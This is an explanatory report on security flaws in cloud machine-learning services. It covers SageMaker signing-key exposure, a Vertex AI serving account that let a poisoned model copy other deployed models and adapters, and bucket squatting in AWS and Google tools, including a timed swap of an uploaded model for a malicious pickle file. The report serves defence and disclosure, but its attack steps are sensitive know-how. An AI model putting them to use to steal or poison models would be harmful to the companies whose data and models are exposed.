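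AWS fixed the flaw by checking the Origin header, which the browser sets to show which site a request came from. The forged requests came from the attacker's notebook, so the victim's notebook would now reject them. AWS made the change on its own servers, and Amiga's account includes no steps for customers to take.

### How common the default settings are

AWS still gives notebook users root access by default because data scientists often need to install their own software. It also offers an automated compliance check, described in *sagemaker-notebook-instance-root-access-check*, that marks any notebook with root access as non-compliant, including those left on the default setting.

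Most organisations seem to keep the default of enabling root access for at least some notebooks. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) found that 91% of organisations that had set up SageMaker had root access enabled in at least one notebook. AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) gives the unrounded figure as 90.5%.

Tenable found a comparable pattern at Google. Of the organisations that had set up Vertex AI Workbench, a Google notebook service, 77% had at least one notebook running under the default Compute Engine service account. This general account for virtual machines is separate from Vertex AI's service agents. In *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments*, Tenable calls the account overly privileged and attributes the problem to providers building services on top of one another, so that new products inherit risky defaults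 from older ones.

Tenable sells products that find such settings, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its sample is limited to organisations that had set up the service in question, presumably ones whose cloud accounts its products scan, and may not be typical. The percentages are also of organisations, not notebooks, so a company with one root-enabled notebook out of two hundred counts the same as a company that never changed the default.

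The Google figure is probably the more worrying of the two. Root access gives a user full control of the notebook machine, including every file on it, but does not expand the execution role's AWS permissions. An intruder on a root-enabled notebook with a narrow role could tamper with the machine but still be unable to open the company's other buckets. An overprivileged account gives access to resources beyond the machine, whether or not the intruder has root.

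### Signing keys in SageMaker's Python library

In 2026, AWS published several bulletins about flaws in the SageMaker Python SDK, the library that data scientists use to start jobs and deploy models from their own code. Three of the flaws involved the same mistake. The library uses pickle to save Python functions or models to S3, and a job or endpoint loads them later. To detect tampering, the library signed each file with an HMAC, a kind of checksum that only someone with a secret key can produce.

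The same key creates and verifies an HMAC, so the machine that loads the file needs a copy. The library stored that copy in the settings of the job, model or pipeline (a saved sequence of jobs). SageMaker returned those settings in plain text to anyone with permission to view the resource's details. A person who could also write to the storage location could replace the file with malicious code and sign it with the key, so that it passed the check.

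| Date | Flaw | Access the attacker needed | Where the code ran | Fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | CVE-2026-1777 | View a training job's details and write to its S3 output | The training job or the victim's own Python session | 2.256.0 and 3.2.0 |
| 14 May | CVE-2026-8596 | View a model's or endpoint's details and write to the model's files | The serving container | 2.257.2 and 3.8.0 |
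| 14 May | CVE-2026-8597 | Write to the model's files | The serving container | 2.257.2 and 3.8.0 |
| 1 September | CVE-2026-83551 | View a pipeline's definition and write to its files | Another user's pipeline | 2.256.0 and 3.11.0 |

NVD's *CVE-2026-1777 Detail* (2026) lists Amazon's severity score for the February flaw as 8.5 out of 10. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1888* (2026), the malicious code could also run on the victim's side when the victim's program collected the results of a remote function. That program could be running on a laptop with access to systems outside AWS.

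AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) covers two flaws in the part of the library that deploys models. The first exposed the signing key, and the second could be exploited without it because the code for Triton, a program that serves models, loaded pickle files without checking a signature. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of the first flaw on 15 May, the day after the bulletin, according to GCVE (2026).

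AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) describes a more thorough repair for pipelines. Version 3 of the library now signs files with a private key that stays on the user's computer, and the pipeline stores only a public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Reading the pipeline's definition therefore no longer helps an attacker forge a file. In version 2, AWS removed the stored key.

AWS fixed one other flaw in February, CVE-2026-1778. Patch Day Alert's *Two AWS bugs you'd never have heard about* explains that the Triton code turned off certificate checks for every secure web connection made after it loaded, apparently to avoid errors when downloading public models. An attacker who intercepted the traffic could have substituted a different model or library and run code in the container.

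Customers have to install these fixes themselves, since the library runs in their own notebooks and containers. Someone using version 3 who upgraded in February had to upgrade again in May and September to fix all the flaws. Even after upgrading, customers must update existing pipelines with the new library, and models built with an affected version may still expose their key until customers rebuild them.

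The need for two permissions may give customers only limited protection, because the AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy grants both. Its holder can view jobs, models and pipelines, and can write to any bucket with "sagemaker" in its name, including the default bucket that SageMaker creates for a customer's files. Two colleagues with that policy in the same account could each have forged the other's files. For customers who could not upgrade immediately, AWS recommended restricting who can view pipeline definitions and giving each user a separate storage location. Separate locations work only if each user's role cannot write to the other users' locations.

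## Theft of fine-tuned models from the serving environment

SageMaker customers choose the role that a model's container runs under, whereas Vertex AI uses an account supplied by Google unless the customer asks for a different one. That account's read access led to the second ModeLeak flaw that Unit 42 reported, which let code hidden in one deployed model copy every other model deployed from the same project.

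### What happens when a model is deployed

A registered model in Vertex AI normally refers to files in a storage folder. According to Google Cloud's *Custom container requirements for inference*, Vertex AI copies these files into a separate bucket that it manages and whose contents the customer cannot update. When the customer deploys the model to an endpoint, Vertex AI starts a container and gives it the address of the copy, and the program in the container loads the files from there.

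The container needs an identity to read the copy. By default, it uses a prediction service account that Google manages and whose permissions customers cannot change. Google Cloud says that the account can read the model's files and advises customers not to rely on it for anything else. This advice does not mean that the account has no other access.

The container runs in a tenant project. Vertex AI creates a separate tenant project for each customer project, according to Google Cloud's white paper *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023). Deployments from the same customer project can therefore share a tenant project.

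Suppose a bank uses one project for a fraud detection model and a language model tuned to answer call-centre questions. A data scientist then tests a third model, downloaded from a public repository, by deploying it in the same project. All three models may now share a tenant project that the bank's staff do not manage and may not know exists.

### From one poisoned model to the rest

Unit 42 trained a harmless model on Vertex AI and exported it. The researchers replaced the container image in the exported files with one that opened a remote shell, then imported and deployed the altered model. A real attacker could publish such a model and wait for someone like the bank's data scientist to import it. Unit 42 acted as both attacker and victim in its own test environment, so it did not measure how likely a company is to be deceived this way.

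The shell ran under the prediction account, custom-online-prediction. The researchers could not list its permissions, but they could ask Google Cloud whether the account had specific ones. They found that it had read-only access to the tenant project.

The researchers then listed the project's resources and found three Kubernetes clusters, one of which was running their model. Google had linked the account's cloud permissions to permissions inside Kubernetes, so they could obtain credentials for the clusters. They tried to create, change and delete resources there and to run commands in other containers, but failed. They could still list what was running, and the lists included the address of the container image for each deployment.

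Vertex AI stored each deployment's image in a separate repository in the tenant project. The first two images the researchers found were their own. They then found three prediction server images, in two clusters, for models that other teams had deployed in the same test project. The prediction account's token let them download these as well, and Unit 42 concluded that it could have downloaded the images of every model deployed in the project.

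The tenant project's buckets held the files of every model that had been deployed to an endpoint, including the adapters of tuned language models, and the researchers could list and copy them. To identify the models, the researchers matched ID numbers in the folder names to names in the customer project's model registry, which they had legitimate access to. A thief with only the stolen token might have found it harder to tell which model was which.

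### Why read-only access was enough

An attacker needs only read permission to steal a model by copying its files. An administrator who reviewed the prediction account might well have considered it low-risk because it could not delete a model or change its answers. Those restrictions limit sabotage but do not prevent theft.

The account needed some read access because a container has to load its own model, but the access it had covered the whole tenant project. If Google had limited each container to the files of its own deployment, the poisoned model's code could have read only the poisoned model.

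Theft by copying is also hard to notice. The models keep working as before, and the copying takes place in a project that Google owns, so it presumably does not appear in the customer's own logs.

Encryption would not have prevented the theft either. Google's white paper describes an option for customers to control the keys that encrypt their adapters. This helps against someone who obtains the stored data without permission to read it through the service. But Cloud Storage decrypts a file for any account that is allowed to read it, and the prediction account had that permission.

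### What a thief gets with an adapter

According to the white paper, which describes the system as of July 2023, an adapter is a separate file because tuning leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains only the adapter. Vertex AI loads the base model and a training set of hundreds of example prompts and responses, trains the adapter, and saves it to a bucket in the tenant project. When an application later sends a question to the endpoint, Vertex AI loads the adapter from storage and sends it with the question to a separate service that holds the base model. That service uses the adapter for that request only and returns the answer.

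A thief who copies the serving buckets therefore gets the adapter without the base model. An adapter is a set of adjustments to one particular model and does not work without it. If Google keeps the base model's weights private, the thief needs a way to apply the adapter to Google's copy. Unit 42 does not report running a stolen adapter.

Unit 42 warns that attackers could reproduce a customer's tuning and that adapters expose sensitive information. Attackers could reproduce the tuning only if they can use the base model with the adapter. Exposure of sensitive information is plausible, because training on confidential records can leave traces of them in the weights, but the researchers did not recover any training data from the adapters they copied. The bank would have good reason to worry about the theft of its call-centre adapter, although a competitor would not immediately gain a working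 assistant.

The risk is greater when the base model is public. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can obtain from its developer, Meta. Customers can choose Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of weights much as described above, or full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. A thief could combine a stolen LoRA adapter with the public model to get a working copy of the fine-tuned model. After full fine-tuning, the stolen weights would be the entire model. Unit 42 does not say which base models its adapters belonged to.

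Ordinary machine learning models are usually self-contained. Google Cloud's *Export AutoML tabular models* explains how to run certain exported models on a customer's own server or with another cloud provider. For the bank, losing the fraud model might be more damaging. Criminals with a private copy could test invented transactions until they found a pattern that the model accepted, and the bank would see none of the attempts.

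Google's console disabled export for tuned language models, but code in a poisoned model could still download their adapters. Disabling the export button removed one way to have Vertex AI copy a model's files to a bucket the customer chooses. The adapter remained in the tenant project, where it had to stay readable for the endpoint to work. Cloud Storage decides whether to release the file by checking the permissions of the account that requests it, not the console setting.

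### The same kind of account in 2026

In research published in June 2026, Hadad got code into a serving container by a different method, which relied on guessing a storage bucket's name. The code sent out an access token for an account again called custom-online-prediction. The token had the broadest scope Google Cloud offers, so only the account's permissions limited what it could do.

With this token, Hadad read the files of other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete TensorFlow model with its trained weights. The token also gave access to the tenant project's logs, which revealed cluster names, active prediction deployments, the addresses of Google's internal container images and Kubernetes identities.

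The account also had access outside the tenant project. In the victim's own project, it could list the names of all BigQuery datasets and tables and read each dataset's access list. Hadad does not report reading the tables' contents. But table names can reveal what a company records about its customers, and the access lists name other accounts that an intruder might try to take over.

| Resource | Published November 2024 | Published June 2026 |
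|---|---|---|
| Other deployments' model files | Copied | Read, including a complete TensorFlow model |
| Adapters of tuned language models | Copied | Not reported |
| Other deployments' container images | Downloaded | Not reported |
| Kubernetes clusters | Listed, with read-only access inside | Names seen in logs |
| Tenant project's logs | Not reported | Read |
| BigQuery in the customer project | Not reported | Names of datasets and tables, and access lists |

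Gaps in the table do not necessarily mean that access was blocked. The 2024 research focused on stealing models, while Hadad mainly investigated how an outsider could get code into the container and listed the token's uses more briefly.

### What the 2024 repair had closed

Unit 42 reported that this flaw, like the one in custom jobs, had been fixed, but did not explain what Google had changed. One of Google Cloud's bulletin lists for Vertex AI has no entries between October 2023 and February 2026, so it does not describe the fix.

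In 2026 the prediction account could again read other models' files, which was the central part of the flaw. Google's repair evidently did not confine the account to its own deployment's files, or a later change undid that restriction. Google may still have stopped the account from obtaining cluster credentials or downloading other deployments' images. It may also have moved the adapters somewhere safer. Any of these changes would have broken part of the 2024 attack, and all are consistent with what Hadad found.

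Hadad describes two fixes that Google made in March and April in response to the 2026 research. They changed how Google's Python library names its staging buckets and checks who owns them. This closed that route into the container but did not change what code could read if it arrived another way, such as in a poisoned model from a public repository. Hadad does not mention any change to the prediction account. Unless Google has narrowed the account's permissions without announcing it, a malicious model deployed today could still read neighbouring models' files, and customers should plan for that.

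### Whose models were at risk

Both studies showed theft among a single customer's deployments. In the 2024 study, the stolen models belonged to other Unit 42 teams that shared a test project. In the 2026 study, the other deployments were in the same tenant project as the compromised one. Neither Unit 42 nor Hadad used a prediction account to read another Google customer's model. Google gives each customer project its own tenant project, which is meant to prevent such access.

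The phrase "cross-tenant" in the title of Hadad's article refers to the attacker's starting point. An outsider working from their own Google Cloud project could run code in the victim's serving environment, and that code then read models there. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) reported that Unit 42 had seen no one exploit the flaw in practice.

Theft within one project can still harm more than one business. A software company might tune a separate model for each of its clients and deploy them all from the same project. Google would regard the company as one customer. If one client supplied a poisoned model for the company to host, the code in that model could copy the other clients' models.

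### Keeping untested models in another project

Unit 42 recommends separating development and test environments from production. This is probably the most useful defence available to customers, because it relies on the one boundary neither attack crossed. If the bank's data scientist had tried the downloaded model in a test-only project, the prediction account would have belonged to a different tenant project from the fraud model and the call-centre adapter.

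The test model has to be in a separate project. A separate endpoint would not be enough, because the models Unit 42 copied were separate deployments and some ran on a different cluster.

Separate projects do not protect the test models from one another, and a test project often contains early versions of valuable models, tuned on the same confidential data. The separation also ends when a model passes its trial. Google Cloud's *Copy a model in Vertex AI Model Registry* describes how to copy a registered model into another project, and recommends this over retraining because a second training run is unlikely to produce an identical model. The copy would include any hidden code, so a poisoned model that behaved normally during testing would arrive in production beside the models that the bank was trying to protect. The bank could keep its most valuable models in projects of their own, but it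 would then have more projects to administer.

### Limiting who may deploy

Unit 42 also advises giving very few people permission to deploy models in a project that contains sensitive models. Applications that only send questions to a model do not need this permission. Google Cloud describes, as an example, a custom role that lets an account call an endpoint but not control it.

This would hinder a malicious employee or an intruder with a stolen password who wanted to deploy a poisoned model. It would do much less in the scenario Unit 42 puts first, in which a data scientist who is authorised to deploy models is deceived by one from a public repository. The victim in Hadad's attack was also an authorised user, deploying what appeared to be their own model. A second person's approval would help only if that person had a way to recognise the danger.

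### Checking imported models

Checks on the model itself address deception more directly, but the available tools check for other things. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) describes several tools that Google offers to protect models from tampering. One of these, Artifact Analysis, scans container images for known vulnerabilities in their software packages. It could miss a custom backdoor, which is not a known vulnerability and could be in an image whose packages are all up to date.

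Binary Authorization, another of these tools, allows only images that a trusted authority has signed, so the protection depends on how carefully that authority examines an image before approving it. Curry and Beanish say the tool works with Google Kubernetes Engine, the service on which customers run their own clusters. They do not say that customers can apply it to the clusters on which Google serves Vertex AI models.

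Accepting only plain weights files from outsiders, and loading them in a container image that the company built itself or got from Google, should protect a company against both the 2024 and 2026 attacks. In the 2024 attack, the malicious code was in the container image, so scanning the weights would have found nothing. In 2026, it was in a pickle file loaded in one of Google's own images. Many published models come only as pickle files or need their own serving code, however, and companies that want to use them still have to inspect that code.

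Hadad's attacker replaced the model after the victim had uploaded it, so checking the file on the data scientist's computer would not have revealed the swap. The victim would have had to compare that file with the one Vertex AI received.

### Reducing what a poisoned model can read

None of these measures changes the prediction account. Customers can replace it with their own service account when they deploy a model, and Google Cloud says this overrides the default access. Code in the container should then obtain a token for the customer's account, although neither Unit 42 nor Hadad reports testing this.

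Google Cloud explains that Vertex AI automatically lets the customer's account read the whole bucket containing the model's copy. If the bank used one account for all its deployments, that account would gain read access to every model's bucket, and a poisoned model could again reach the others. A separate account for each deployment avoids this, provided that Vertex AI does not put several models in one bucket. Google allows at most 20 custom accounts per project in each region for its prediction service, so a project with more deployments would have to share some accounts or move some models to another project.

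## Storage bucket names that outsiders can guess

In bucket squatting, an attacker creates a storage bucket under a name that they expect the victim's software to use later. When the software stores its files, they go into the attacker's bucket. The attacker doesn't need an account in the victim's environment or anyone there to deploy a malicious model.

This is possible because Google Cloud and AWS have traditionally required bucket names to be unique across all their customers. If one company owns a bucket called `quarterly-reports`, nobody else on the same cloud can create one with that name. Programs request a bucket by name and reach whichever bucket has that name, regardless of who owns it.

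The attack requires two faults in the program. First, the program builds the bucket's name from facts that an outsider can learn, such as the name of the service, the region (the group of data centres in use) and the customer's account number, so an attacker can work out which bucket to create. Second, it checks only whether the bucket exists, not who owns it, so it will use a stranger's bucket. Programs of this kind create the bucket if it is missing and otherwise use the existing one, presumably because their developers assumed that it was left over from an earlier run.

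*Kicking the Bucket*, a post by Amiad for Focal Security, gives the example of an organisation that stores its logs in a new bucket every month, named after the year and month. An attacker who noticed the pattern in February could create the March bucket first and receive the organisation's logs from 1 March. The February bucket would be safe because the organisation already owned it.

Machine learning platforms usually create a separate default bucket in each region, so a company that has used a platform in Virginia for years may still be exposed when it first uses the platform in Frankfurt.

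The attacker also has to open the bucket to the victim. Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* describes flaws found in six AWS services in February 2024. To exploit the one in CloudFormation, the AWS service that creates resources from templates, the researchers first squatted a bucket and left it private. The victim's upload failed with an error, so the attack only stopped the victim from using the feature. Once the researchers let outsiders read and write, the upload succeeded, and they could read the template and alter it before CloudFormation used it. An attacker who knows the victim's account number can open the bucket to that account alone.

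### Training data in SageMaker Canvas

One of the six services was SageMaker. SageMaker Canvas, a visual tool for building models without writing code, stored its files in a bucket that SageMaker automatically created and named `sagemaker-{Region}-{Account-ID}`. Anyone who knew a company's account ID could create that bucket first in any region where the company had not yet used the service.

Suppose an analyst at a hospital group starts using Canvas in a new region and imports three years of admissions records to predict which patients will return within a month. Canvas writes the records to the attacker's bucket and later reads them back to train the model. The attacker can keep a copy and can also edit the records before training. For example, the attacker could delete the return visits of patients with one illness so that the model underestimates their risk.

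Aqua Security regarded the SageMaker flaw as a risk of data leaks and manipulation, whereas the CloudFormation flaw could give an attacker control of the whole account. The consequences differ because Canvas reads a dataset as numbers and text, while CloudFormation treats a template as instructions. An altered template could make CloudFormation create an administrator role, if the person deploying the template had permission to create one.

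The milder flaw could still be very serious for the hospital, since the records might be the most sensitive thing in its account. Altered training data may also be harder to find than an unexpected administrator role, which appears in the account's list of roles. The researchers found that altered code could be hard to see in AWS Glue, because the AWS console kept showing the victim's original script from a cache while Glue ran the attacker's version.

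AWS had fixed SageMaker before the researchers published their work in August 2024. If the expected bucket name is taken, the fixed services either add a number to it or prompt the user to choose another, so they no longer use the attacker's bucket.

### Counting the possible names

CloudFormation's bucket names contained a string of 12 characters, each a lower-case letter or a digit, which allows 36¹², or about 4.7 × 10¹⁸, possible strings. A program that tried a million every second would need about 150,000 years to try them all.

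The SageMaker bucket name had no random part, so an attacker who knew a company's account ID could work out the one possible name in each region. AWS had 33 regions at the time, so 33 buckets would cover every region where the company might use Canvas. An attacker who knew nothing about the company would have to guess among only 10¹² possible 12-digit account IDs, several million times fewer than the possible strings in CloudFormation's bucket names.

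The attacker can find out which of the 33 names are taken, because a simple web request shows whether a bucket exists. If the company has Canvas buckets in four regions, the attacker can create buckets with the other 29 names and wait. Aqua Security calls this technique "Bucket Monopoly". A company with Canvas buckets in every region would be safe only until AWS opened another. AWS had at least 37 regions by March 2026.

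CloudFormation's random string also gave less protection than its length suggests, because AWS used the same string for an account in every region. Anyone who saw one of an account's CloudFormation bucket names could work out the others by changing the region. These names become public when developers paste them into code or bug reports. *Breaching AWS Accounts Through Shadow Resources*, the 2024 Black Hat slides by Kadkoda, Katchinskiy and Itach, reports finding around 1,000 of the strings in open-source material. The researchers therefore recommend a new random value for each region in each account.

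### Whether account IDs are secret

AWS tells customers to share account IDs carefully but says they are "not considered secret, sensitive, or confidential". Aqua Security's researchers, however, argue that customers should treat them as secrets, because an attacker needed only the ID to squat the SageMaker bucket and others like it, and similar flaws may remain undiscovered. Grzelak, who studied SageMaker's startup scripts, has also argued for keeping the IDs private.

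The researchers' own evidence suggests that keeping an account ID secret is a poor defence, although they are right that a leaked ID helped the attacker. A company that starts keeping its ID secret now cannot know who already has it. A search of the code-sharing site GitHub for one common format that includes account IDs returned 157,000 results, and another researcher collected nearly 197,000 different IDs from the names of storage buckets. Anyone with an AWS access key ID, the non-secret half of a long-term credential, can calculate the account ID from it, and the IDs of large organisations appear in public lists.

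Keeping account IDs out of public code takes little effort and slows down a casual attacker. However, many customers will be exposed if a service's security depends on their account IDs staying private.

Google has a similar problem with project IDs and project numbers, which customers also reveal in ordinary use. Amiad found a squatting flaw in Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers, in which the public web address of a customer's application contained everything needed to predict the bucket's name.

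### Models saved in Vertex AI Experiments

Amiad also found the fault in Vertex AI Experiments, a feature for comparing training runs. Google's Python library can save a model as part of an experiment and load it later. If the user had not chosen a bucket, the library used one whose name consisted of the project ID, the words "vertex-staging" and the region. It did not check who owned that bucket.

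The saved experiments included pickle files, so an attacker who owned the bucket could replace a saved model with a file containing malicious code. The code would run when an engineer loaded the experiment, whether in a Vertex AI notebook or on the engineer's own computer. Amiad points out that the attacker would then control that machine and could act under the engineer's identity.

The flaw, CVE-2026-2473, affected Vertex AI Experiments from version 1.21.0 up to, but not including, version 1.133.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* (2026). The same entry states that an attacker with no account in the victim's environment could run code there, steal models and poison them. Google Cloud's *Changelog* for the library dates the first affected version to January 2023 and the fixed version to January 2026, so the flaw lasted almost exactly three years.

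Google gave the flaw a severity score of 7.7 out of 10, or "High", under version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard method for rating vulnerabilities. Tenable's *CVE-2026-2473* (2026) also lists a score of 9.8, or "Critical", under version 3. The version 4 score reflects an attack that requires certain conditions and some action by a user, while the version 3 score is based on an attack that involves no user. Google's score describes the flaw better, because the attack works only if the bucket's name is still free and an engineer loads the experiment.

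In a separate assessment of the likelihood of exploitation, reproduced in GCVE (2026), CISA knew of no exploitation and did not consider the attack automatable, but rated its technical impact as "total". These ratings fit bucket squatting well. An attacker can create dozens of buckets with a script, but then has to wait for a particular customer to use a particular feature in a new region.

Google Cloud told customers they did not need to do anything. However, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2500* (2026) lists the Python library as an affected package, and customers install that library on their own machines. A notebook with an old version would presumably keep using the guessable name.

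### Swapping a model between upload and reading

In March 2026, two months after Google fixed Experiments, Hadad reported the same fault in the function for uploading models to Vertex AI's registry. The function named its default staging bucket by the same pattern and checked only whether the bucket existed. This fault allowed the attack that put Hadad's code in a serving container, where it could read other models' files.

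The attack worked only if the default staging bucket did not already exist in the region and the victim did not specify another one. The first condition held for any project that had not used Vertex AI in that region. Many users would also meet the second, since the setting is optional and the library is designed to work without it. The attacker needed a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID.

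Hadad first created the expected bucket in the attacker's project and allowed any signed-in Google Cloud identity to read files and add new ones. The permissions had to be this broad because the victim's account would upload the model and a Vertex AI service agent would then read it.

The attacker has to replace the file between those two events. In one demonstration, Hadad measured the gap at about 2.5 seconds, which is too short for a person to react, and a program that checks the bucket periodically could miss it. The attack instead used a Cloud Function, a small program that Google Cloud ran automatically when a new file arrived in the bucket. The function replaced the model with a prepared pickle file.

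| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The victim's library uploads the model, a file of 601 bytes |
| 804 ms | The attacker's function detects the new file |
| 1,433 ms | The function replaces it with a malicious file of 2,945 bytes |
| 2,460 ms | The Vertex AI service agent reads the malicious file |

The attacker replaced the model with about a second to spare. Waiting for the function to react took up more than half of the time before the replacement, and the swap itself took 629 milliseconds. These figures come from a tiny test model. The function downloaded the original model before replacing it, so the margin could be smaller for a large model.

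The attacker had to make the swap in time to run malicious code. Even if the swap came too late, the attacker could still copy the model, because the victim had uploaded it to the attacker's bucket.

The victim in Hadad's example used ordinary upload code, like that found in tutorials, and a careful colleague would not have caught a mistake in it. The victim got no warning that somebody else owned the bucket or that the file had changed.

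### Why the code waited for deployment

The service agent read the malicious file less than three seconds after the upload, but it copied the contents without running the code inside. That code would run only when a Python program loaded the pickle file to rebuild the model.

When the victim deployed the model to an endpoint, Vertex AI started a serving container that used Joblib to load the model. The attacker's code then sent out the container's access token.

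Once the service agent had read the file, the attacker could therefore no longer swap it, but the malicious version would remain. The customer might deploy the model that afternoon or three weeks later, and the attacker would only need to keep a server ready to receive the token. If the customer never deployed the model, the code would never run in the serving container, but the attacker would still have a copy of the original file.

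During the delay, the victim could also have noticed that the file had grown from 601 bytes to 2,945, but few people have a reason to check a file's size.

Squatting one bucket can thus have quite different results, depending on which files the software keeps there and what it does with them.

| Software | Fact the attacker needs | Files in the bucket | When an altered file takes effect | Main effect |
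|---|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker Canvas | Account ID | Training data | When Canvas reads the dataset | Leaked data and inaccurate models |
| CloudFormation | The account's 12-character string | Templates | When the user deploys the template | New resources, possibly an administrator role |
| Vertex AI Experiments | Project ID | Saved models | When an engineer loads the experiment | Code on the engineer's machine |
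| Vertex AI model upload | Project ID | Models for the registry | When the user deploys the model | Code in Google's serving container |

### Why Google's library still had the fault in 2026

Aqua's researchers presented their work at two large security conferences in August 2024 and warned that other services and open-source projects probably had the same fault. Surprisingly, given that warning, outsiders found the fault twice in Google's library in 2026.

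One reason is that the fault was older than Aqua's warning. Google Cloud's changelog shows that version 1.21.0, the first version affected by CVE-2026-2473, also introduced saving certain models to Experiments. Google released it in January 2023, some 19 months before the conference talks. In that feature, at least, Google's developers used the pattern before it was known to be dangerous and failed to find it afterwards.

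It is less clear when the fault entered the upload function. Hadad names versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 as affected, but these were just the newest at the time of testing. Google released three more versions before its first repair. Those presumably had the fault too, and many earlier versions may also have had it.

A fault like this is also easy to miss in testing. The risky code runs only when the user leaves out an optional setting. A developer who tries it will see the library create a bucket on the first run and reuse it on the second, as intended. The problem appears only if the project's expected bucket already belongs to someone else.

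None of this explains why the upload function still had the flaw in early 2026, when Google already knew about the problem. Google's January fix to Experiments made users supply a storage location when saving a model, so the library no longer had to generate one. But the upload function kept generating the same name. Google published its bulletin about Experiments on 20 February, and Hadad reported the upload flaw 13 days later.

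Google had also dealt with a third case by then. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1727* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes guessable bucket names in Agentspace, a Google product for searching and automating work across a company's data. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1. Amiad, who also found this flaw, says an attacker could have read and changed data that Agentspace was importing from a company's databases. Google had protected all versions released after 12 December 2025.

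Google fixed the same mistake in Agentspace in December, in Experiments in January and in model uploads from March. It seems to have responded to individual reports rather than searching all its products for the pattern after the first one. Searching the library's code for "vertex-staging" when it fixed Experiments would probably have led Google to the upload function.

Google had started to address the pickle half of the problem in version 1.140.0, released the day before Hadad's report. According to the changelog, that version added safeguards and warnings about code execution when loading pickled models. Hadad's attack still worked on it, presumably because the serving container, not the library on the victim's machine, loaded the malicious file.

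### Finding the flaw with a language model

Hadad used a large language model to search the library's code for places where it created something in the cloud and the user's input, or a fact about the project, affected the result. Hadad repeatedly narrowed the model's focus and told it which patterns to look for, and says this kind of analysis used to take days and is now much faster.

Hadad does not say which language model this was or how many false leads it produced, so it is hard to judge how much the model contributed. A person still had to know that a predictable bucket name was worth looking for, build the attack and measure the timing.

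In 2024, Aqua Security's researchers used a more laborious method. They read AWS's documentation, searched GitHub for names that appeared to combine a service, a number and a region, and wrote a tool called TrailShark to show which buckets AWS created as they clicked through its services. They examined a few dozen services this way. Outsiders can only watch what AWS's services do, because the services run on AWS's own machines. Google's Python library is open source, so anybody with access to a capable language model can have the model read every line. This is equally easy for attackers, researchers and Google.

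### Random names and ownership checks

Google fixed the upload function's two faults in separate releases. Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March, added a random value, called a version 4 UUID, to the default bucket's name. A full UUID of this type has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so an attacker could not realistically guess the name. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added a check that the bucket belongs to the user's own project.

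A program that gives a bucket a random name has to record the name or create another bucket the next time it needs one, whereas it can work out a predictable name again whenever necessary. CloudFormation partly avoided this problem by using the same random string in the names of an account's buckets in every region, so one leaked name was enough to predict the others.

An ownership check still works when the bucket name is public. If Canvas had checked the owner, the hospital's records would have stayed out of the attacker's bucket even though the attacker knew the account ID. But the attacker can still take the name, and a program that can use only that name will then stop working. After AWS's first fix to CloudFormation, the researchers reported that an attacker could still block a customer from using the upload feature this way, and AWS had to fix it again.

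A random name keeps an attacker from creating the bucket first, and an ownership check protects the customer if the name leaks or a developer later makes it predictable again.

Hadad advises customers to upgrade to version 1.148.0 or later and to name their own staging bucket when they upload a model from their computer. The Hacker News adds that they should check every place where the library runs, including notebooks, training pipelines and automated build systems. A large company could have many such places, and one forgotten notebook with an old version is enough for the attack to work.

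### Policy conditions on the bucket's owner

On AWS, an administrator can use the `aws:ResourceAccount` condition in a role's policy to limit the role to buckets owned by a particular account. If a program running under that role then tries to write to an attacker's bucket, AWS blocks the request, even if the program is outdated and doesn't check who owns the bucket.

Without such a condition, permissions based on names can help the attacker. The ready-made policy AmazonSageMakerFullAccess covers buckets with "sagemaker" in their names, including a squatted Canvas bucket.

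The condition can also block legitimate work. Some AWS services need files from buckets in other accounts, and companies often share datasets with partners, so Aqua Security advises testing the condition before applying it. The administrator may have to list several trusted accounts or exempt some roles.

People may also work around the condition without realising what it does. AWS already included it in the role that it created for EMR Studio, a tool for processing large datasets. When the researchers squatted the studio's bucket, the condition made the setup fail with an error. A user who wanted to get on with the work would quite naturally try one of two workarounds. They could choose an existing role with wider access to S3, and the setup would then succeed using the attacker's bucket. They could also build a new role from the permissions that AWS displayed on the screen, but these left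 out the condition.

Developers can make the same check in their own programs. A request to S3 can include the bucket's expected owner, and S3 rejects the request if the owner is different. This is useful for scripts that create their own buckets, but developers have to add the check to each one.

Google Cloud customers can also use VPC Service Controls, which draw a boundary around a set of services and which Amiad lists as one defence against squatting. Focal Security also recommends naming buckets after an internet domain, such as `logs.example.com`, because Google first makes customers prove that they own the domain. Google Cloud gives the same advice for important data and tells customers to avoid predictable bucket names, although its own library was using them by default. But domain names would not have helped in Hadad's attack, because the library chose the bucket's name for the customer.

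### Account namespaces in Amazon S3

On 12 March 2026, AWS announced that customers could create buckets in a set of names reserved for their own account and region (*Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*). The feature was available in 37 regions at no extra cost.

A name in the reserved set consists of a prefix that the customer chooses, the account ID, the region and the letters "an". AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* explains that AWS rejects any request from another account to create a bucket with such a name. Customers can therefore use predictable names, which are convenient for scripts and templates, without the risk of squatting.

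Every bucket in the new system has its owner's account ID in its name, so AWS evidently does not expect customers to keep these IDs secret. Knowing the ID no longer helps an attacker claim one of these names.

Customers cannot rename existing buckets, but AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* says these continue to work as before. To put an old bucket's contents under a protected name, a customer has to create a new bucket, copy the files and update every program, policy and training job that refers to the old one. AWS does not consider this necessary for most customers and recommends using the new system for new buckets and moving old ones only for a specific reason.

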